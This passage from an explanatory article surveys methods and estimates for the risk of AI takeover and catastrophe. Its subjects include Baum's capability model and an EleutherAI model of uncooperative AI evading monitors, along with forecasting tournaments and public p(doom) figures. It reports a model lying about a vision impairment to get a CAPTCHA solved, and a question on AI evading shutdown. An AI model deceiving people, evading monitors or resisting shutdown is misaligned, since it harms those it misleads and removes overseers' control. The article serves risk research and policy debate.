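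Baum and colleagues thought the details were more valuable than the final number. For example, confining an AI by cutting it off from the outside world should make containment less likely to fail, but could also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. If confinement lowers the probability of containment failing by 0.1 and raises the probability of the AI failing to learn human values by 0.1, the product of the two stays at 0.2 with Goertzel's numbers (0.5 × 0.4 becomes 0.4 × 0.5). With Bostrom's, it falls from 0.54 to 0.5, so confinement helps a little. The real sizes of these effects are unknown.

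### Takeover by language models

By 2024 there were actual systems to examine. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the characteristics that an AI might need to take over the world with those that language models had shown. He used seven characteristics, mostly from Bostrom's book. Six are capabilities:

- improving its own intelligence
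- planning against intelligent opposition
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing technology
- producing economic value

The seventh is having dangerous goals. Baum wrote the risk as

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7),

where P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe. He did not calculate R, because nobody knows how the capabilities combine. An AI that manipulates people well may need less skill at hacking, for example, since it can ask someone for a password.

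Baum found that the models of the time fell well short. Planning was the most obvious weakness. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, it produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Models could help people with hacking and research but did not appear able to run whole operations themselves. They did better at manipulation. In one well-known incident, a model claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites.

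Baum judged it unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, that those models could take over. He did not put the probability at zero, because they might have had capabilities that nobody had found or that they were concealing. He was less sure about future models, although he suspected that deep learning, the technique behind them, had fundamental limits.

The judgement about capabilities is now out of date. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out complex plans autonomously among the abilities that have advanced rapidly. Hacking and planning were two of the areas where Baum had seen large gaps. He had recommended watching for such changes as warning signs that might justify stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger was resolved. His method still works, but someone would have to repeat the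 comparison with current models.

Baum also doubted that expert elicitation would help much with future AI models, because there may be no experts on questions such as how likely those models are to take over. Beard, Rowe and Fox had recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular. If Baum is right, a more elaborate procedure could, like weighted aggregation, require more resources without producing much better answers.

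### Newer quantitative models

Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models. A more recent model, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is about AI that increasingly produces its own successors. It divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. People and cooperative AI build more cooperative AI and develop monitoring tools to find and fix bad behaviour, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative AI propagates itself and gets better at evading the monitors.

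With EleutherAI's best guesses for the inputs, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes lead to a full takeover. This 25% is a share of labour and is unrelated to the 25% probability in the 2017 paper. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with different inputs, the uncooperative share stayed low permanently in some runs and kept rising in others.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how small changes can have such large effects. Suppose that each year leakage adds 5 percentage points to the uncooperative share, propagation adds 10% of the existing share, and monitoring removes 30% of it. The share settles at 25%, where the 5 points from leakage balance a net removal of 20% of the share. If propagation rises to 25% a year, net removal falls to 5% of the share, and the share climbs towards 100%.

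EleutherAI thinks that almost all current uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage, because uncooperative AI cannot yet sustain itself without human help. That makes the propagation rate hard to measure before it becomes important. EleutherAI proposes keeping old models and retesting them with new tools. If retesting keeps revealing more misbehaviour, today's tests are probably missing a good deal too.

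Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two other approaches, mainly for deliberate misuse of AI. In the scenario-based approach, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, analysts choose a specific attack and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm results. They start with historical data, then ask experts how much AI changes each number, using the AI's scores on standard tests as a guide. A computer then samples repeatedly from the experts' ranges to estimate a range for yearly damage.

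Small improvements at each step can add up. If an attack has five independent steps with a 50% chance of success each, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time and expected damage is 2.5 times as high. If AI also doubles the number of attackers, expected damage is five times as high. (These numbers are invented too.)

The other approach, by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set level of risk, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but a standard one cannot represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its tables also grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Murray and Jackson both co-wrote the workshop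 paper, so its comparison is not independent.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all these relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes.

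This complicates Baum's second argument. In 2017, Baum and colleagues thought AI risk models were still simple enough that more detail would improve them, although they accepted that a model could have too much. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justified more complexity. Additional detail can make a model look precise while its results depend on guesses. More investment may still improve the estimates, but it would probably help more if spent on better evidence.

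Researchers would also need evidence to check the models. Analysts can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. For instance, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions change. This can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model may still be wrong even if its conclusions stay the same.

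In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks companies that sign to use "state of the art" methods to model the most serious risks. The code does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. They recommend using several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-enabled attacks but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and someone choosing between safeguards may need only the ranking.

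## When a decision needs a probability, and the dispute over supplying one

Baum's third argument in the reply, given in the abstract, is that analyses should support real decisions about managing risk and not be mere academic exercises. He also says that these decisions only sometimes need a probability. The two claims are linked by a further premise, that a probability matters to a decision only if its plausible values favour different choices. Otherwise, finding the right value won't change what anyone should do.

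Take an invented example. A precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. Judged by average costs and benefits, it pays if

p × $100 billion > $10 million,

where p is the probability of the loss without the precaution. The break-even point is 0.01%. Experts whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10% disagree by a factor of 100, yet all of them should buy the precaution. If it costs $5 billion, the break-even point is 5%. Someone who estimates 0.1% should then refuse and someone who estimates 10% should pay.

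Few precautions work perfectly. If this one removes only a tenth of the risk, both break-even points rise tenfold, to 0.1% and 50%. The cheap version then only just breaks even at the lowest expert estimate, and the expensive version isn't worth buying at any of the experts' estimates. An analyst might do more good by studying how well the precaution works than by refining p.

The same arithmetic gives the value of better information. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and a study could find out which. Without the study, p averages 5.5%, so the $5 billion precaution has an expected net gain of $0.5 billion. With the study, people would buy the precaution only if p turned out to be 10%. They would gain $5 billion half the time, which raises the expected net gain to $2.5 billion, so the study is worth up to $2 billion. For the $10 million precaution, the study is worth nothing, because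 people should buy it whether p is 1% or 10%. Anthony Barrett, who built the fault trees with Baum, applied a cost-effectiveness approach to this subject in *Value of GCR Information* (2017), a paper in GCRI's *Publications*.

Baum's argument is weaker for a government with a fixed budget, which can't fund every worthwhile precaution. To choose among them, it needs to know at least the relative sizes of the risks. Probabilities also matter when an action lowers one risk and raises another, as spraying particles into the stratosphere might.

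In the third point of their rejoinder, Beard and colleagues say that the context in which someone quantifies a risk affects which kinds of claim are appropriate. For example, Nicholas Stern put the chance of extinction within a century at about 10%. He assumed a 0.1% chance each year, which compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. This rough number was good enough because he needed it only to choose a discount rate, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would need a better one.

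In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six overall and one in ten from AI alone. He meant his estimates to show the right order of magnitude and thought each risk could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, which is precise enough to decide on the $10 million precaution in the first example but too vague to decide on the $5 billion one.

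### Objections to using AI estimates in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on existing estimates of AI existential risk, though they don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and that a probability helps to justify the policy only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

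Narayanan and Kapoor say a probability could come from past events, theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past events, but past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are very weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers combine past events with theory. They can count thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they do. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

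Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a forecaster with a good record may habitually exaggerate rare risks, because the record would hardly show it. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets a better logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

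A better test needs far fewer questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. That is still a lot of questions, and skill at answering them would have to carry over to AI catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimating too, but set them aside because they think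 the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

They also worry that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the break-even probability falls below any estimate anyone would give, and every precaution is justified. A decision can then be the same across all plausible probabilities merely because of the value someone placed on the future. This is also a problem for Baum's test.

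Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". This is close to Baum's position but stricter. The $10 million precaution would fail their test, since it wastes money if there is no risk. A commenter on the essay objected that the risk could also be high, so policies should do well in that case too. The commenter also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The burden of proof determines who has to argue for a restriction, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter, because the risk may be large even if nobody can prove it.

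The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the high estimates themselves. In a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that the evidence for several of them, including some of Ord's, is too thin. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he also argues that a high risk weakens the usual case for reducing it. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the probability of extinction is r in every century. People who survive this century can then expect a total value of v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

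fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether r is 1% or 20%. Many people who give high estimates expect the danger to pass after a few centuries. If it does, survivors can look forward to much more than v/r. Thorstad questions that assumption.

### The case for stating a number

Defenders of quantification answer that a decision-maker who refuses to give a number still acts on one. A government that believes the $5 billion precaution would work but turns it down behaves as if p were below 5%. If it stated its estimate, others could ask for the evidence, and it could revise the estimate when new evidence arrived.

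Numbers also reveal disagreements that are easy to miss in words. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. That was about a thousand times the probability they would call optimistic. Without the 15%, nobody would have noticed how differently Khan understood the word, though Narayanan and Kapoor take the example as a sign that such figures communicate badly.

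The argument about hidden numbers has limits. A government may reject a precaution because it doubts the precaution would work, so its choice doesn't reveal a value for p. A stated number can also be more persuasive than its evidence justifies. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim with no data behind it. Publishing the reasoning with the number would help, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do this.

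### Whether discussion narrows the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It is the largest attempt so far at the structured elicitation that Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted. Its 169 participants were specialists or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They made forecasts and discussed them in four stages, and could earn money by persuading others.

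Few people changed their minds, and the experts and superforecasters ended far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe from AI, Hadshar reports medians of 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

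The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later assessed the two groups' near-term forecasts, using the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts came closer on AI but were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change, but the median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

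None of this settled whose long-run forecasts to trust, because short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress are still a problem for them, since anyone who expects slow progress has less reason to worry about a catastrophe this century.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than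 the arguments they had heard. For example, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

Structured discussion barely narrowed the gap, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer. One of the best was whether the testing organisation now called METR would find that an AI could operate on its own and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement came from their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what had happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

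The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the probability of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. One participant thought the policy response to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This is Baum's third argument applied to AI, and it suggests that a disagreement over probabilities need not affect every decision.

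Surveys collect estimates from more people but require less work from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who were asked and answered one question, on the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", gave a median of 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A different group can give a very different answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% to a similar question before the event began.

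AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, held another round in 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That survey question was directly about a decision, and people can agree on a decision even if their probabilities of catastrophe are very different.

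The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey from May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An estimate that leaves out the speed of progress therefore combines two quite different forecasts.

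Language models also make forecasts now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median probability of 6% for such a catastrophe by 2050, compared with the expert panel's 2%. Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 survey's question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Nine in ten of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that people might similarly treat published medians as a starting point for their own estimates.

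These medians are hard to compare, since the questions differ in both the outcome and the deadline:

| Group | Outcome from AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, worried group (2023) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics (2023) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
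| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Expert panel (2026) | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading language models (2026) | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| 241 language models (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

### Public estimates in 2026

In September 2026 the estimates became front-page news. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reported a warning from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50% without giving a period.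 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People call such a figure p(doom), for "probability of doom". Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. These differences are easily lost when people repeat an estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute, introducing its language-model forecasts, gave his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. Shendruk, while criticising Hubinger's figure, changed its deadline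 from the next decade to 2030.

Some people who give estimates put little trust in them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has suggested a probability of 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. People can also warn of a risk without giving a number. In Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

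Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and that even an accurate prediction may not help with a decision. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Someone who regulates AI could likewise learn more from an account of how a catastrophe might happen than from its probability.

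The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses numbers more practically. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. If mathematicians can reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they save over eight million lives on average. He is very unsure how large the risk is, but his calculation depends only on the size of the reduction. Nobody has good evidence for the 0.1% either. Even if the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the institute would save more than 8,000 lives on average, which would still be an excellent result for a small group of researchers. The argument would fail if their work made dangerous AI easier to build.
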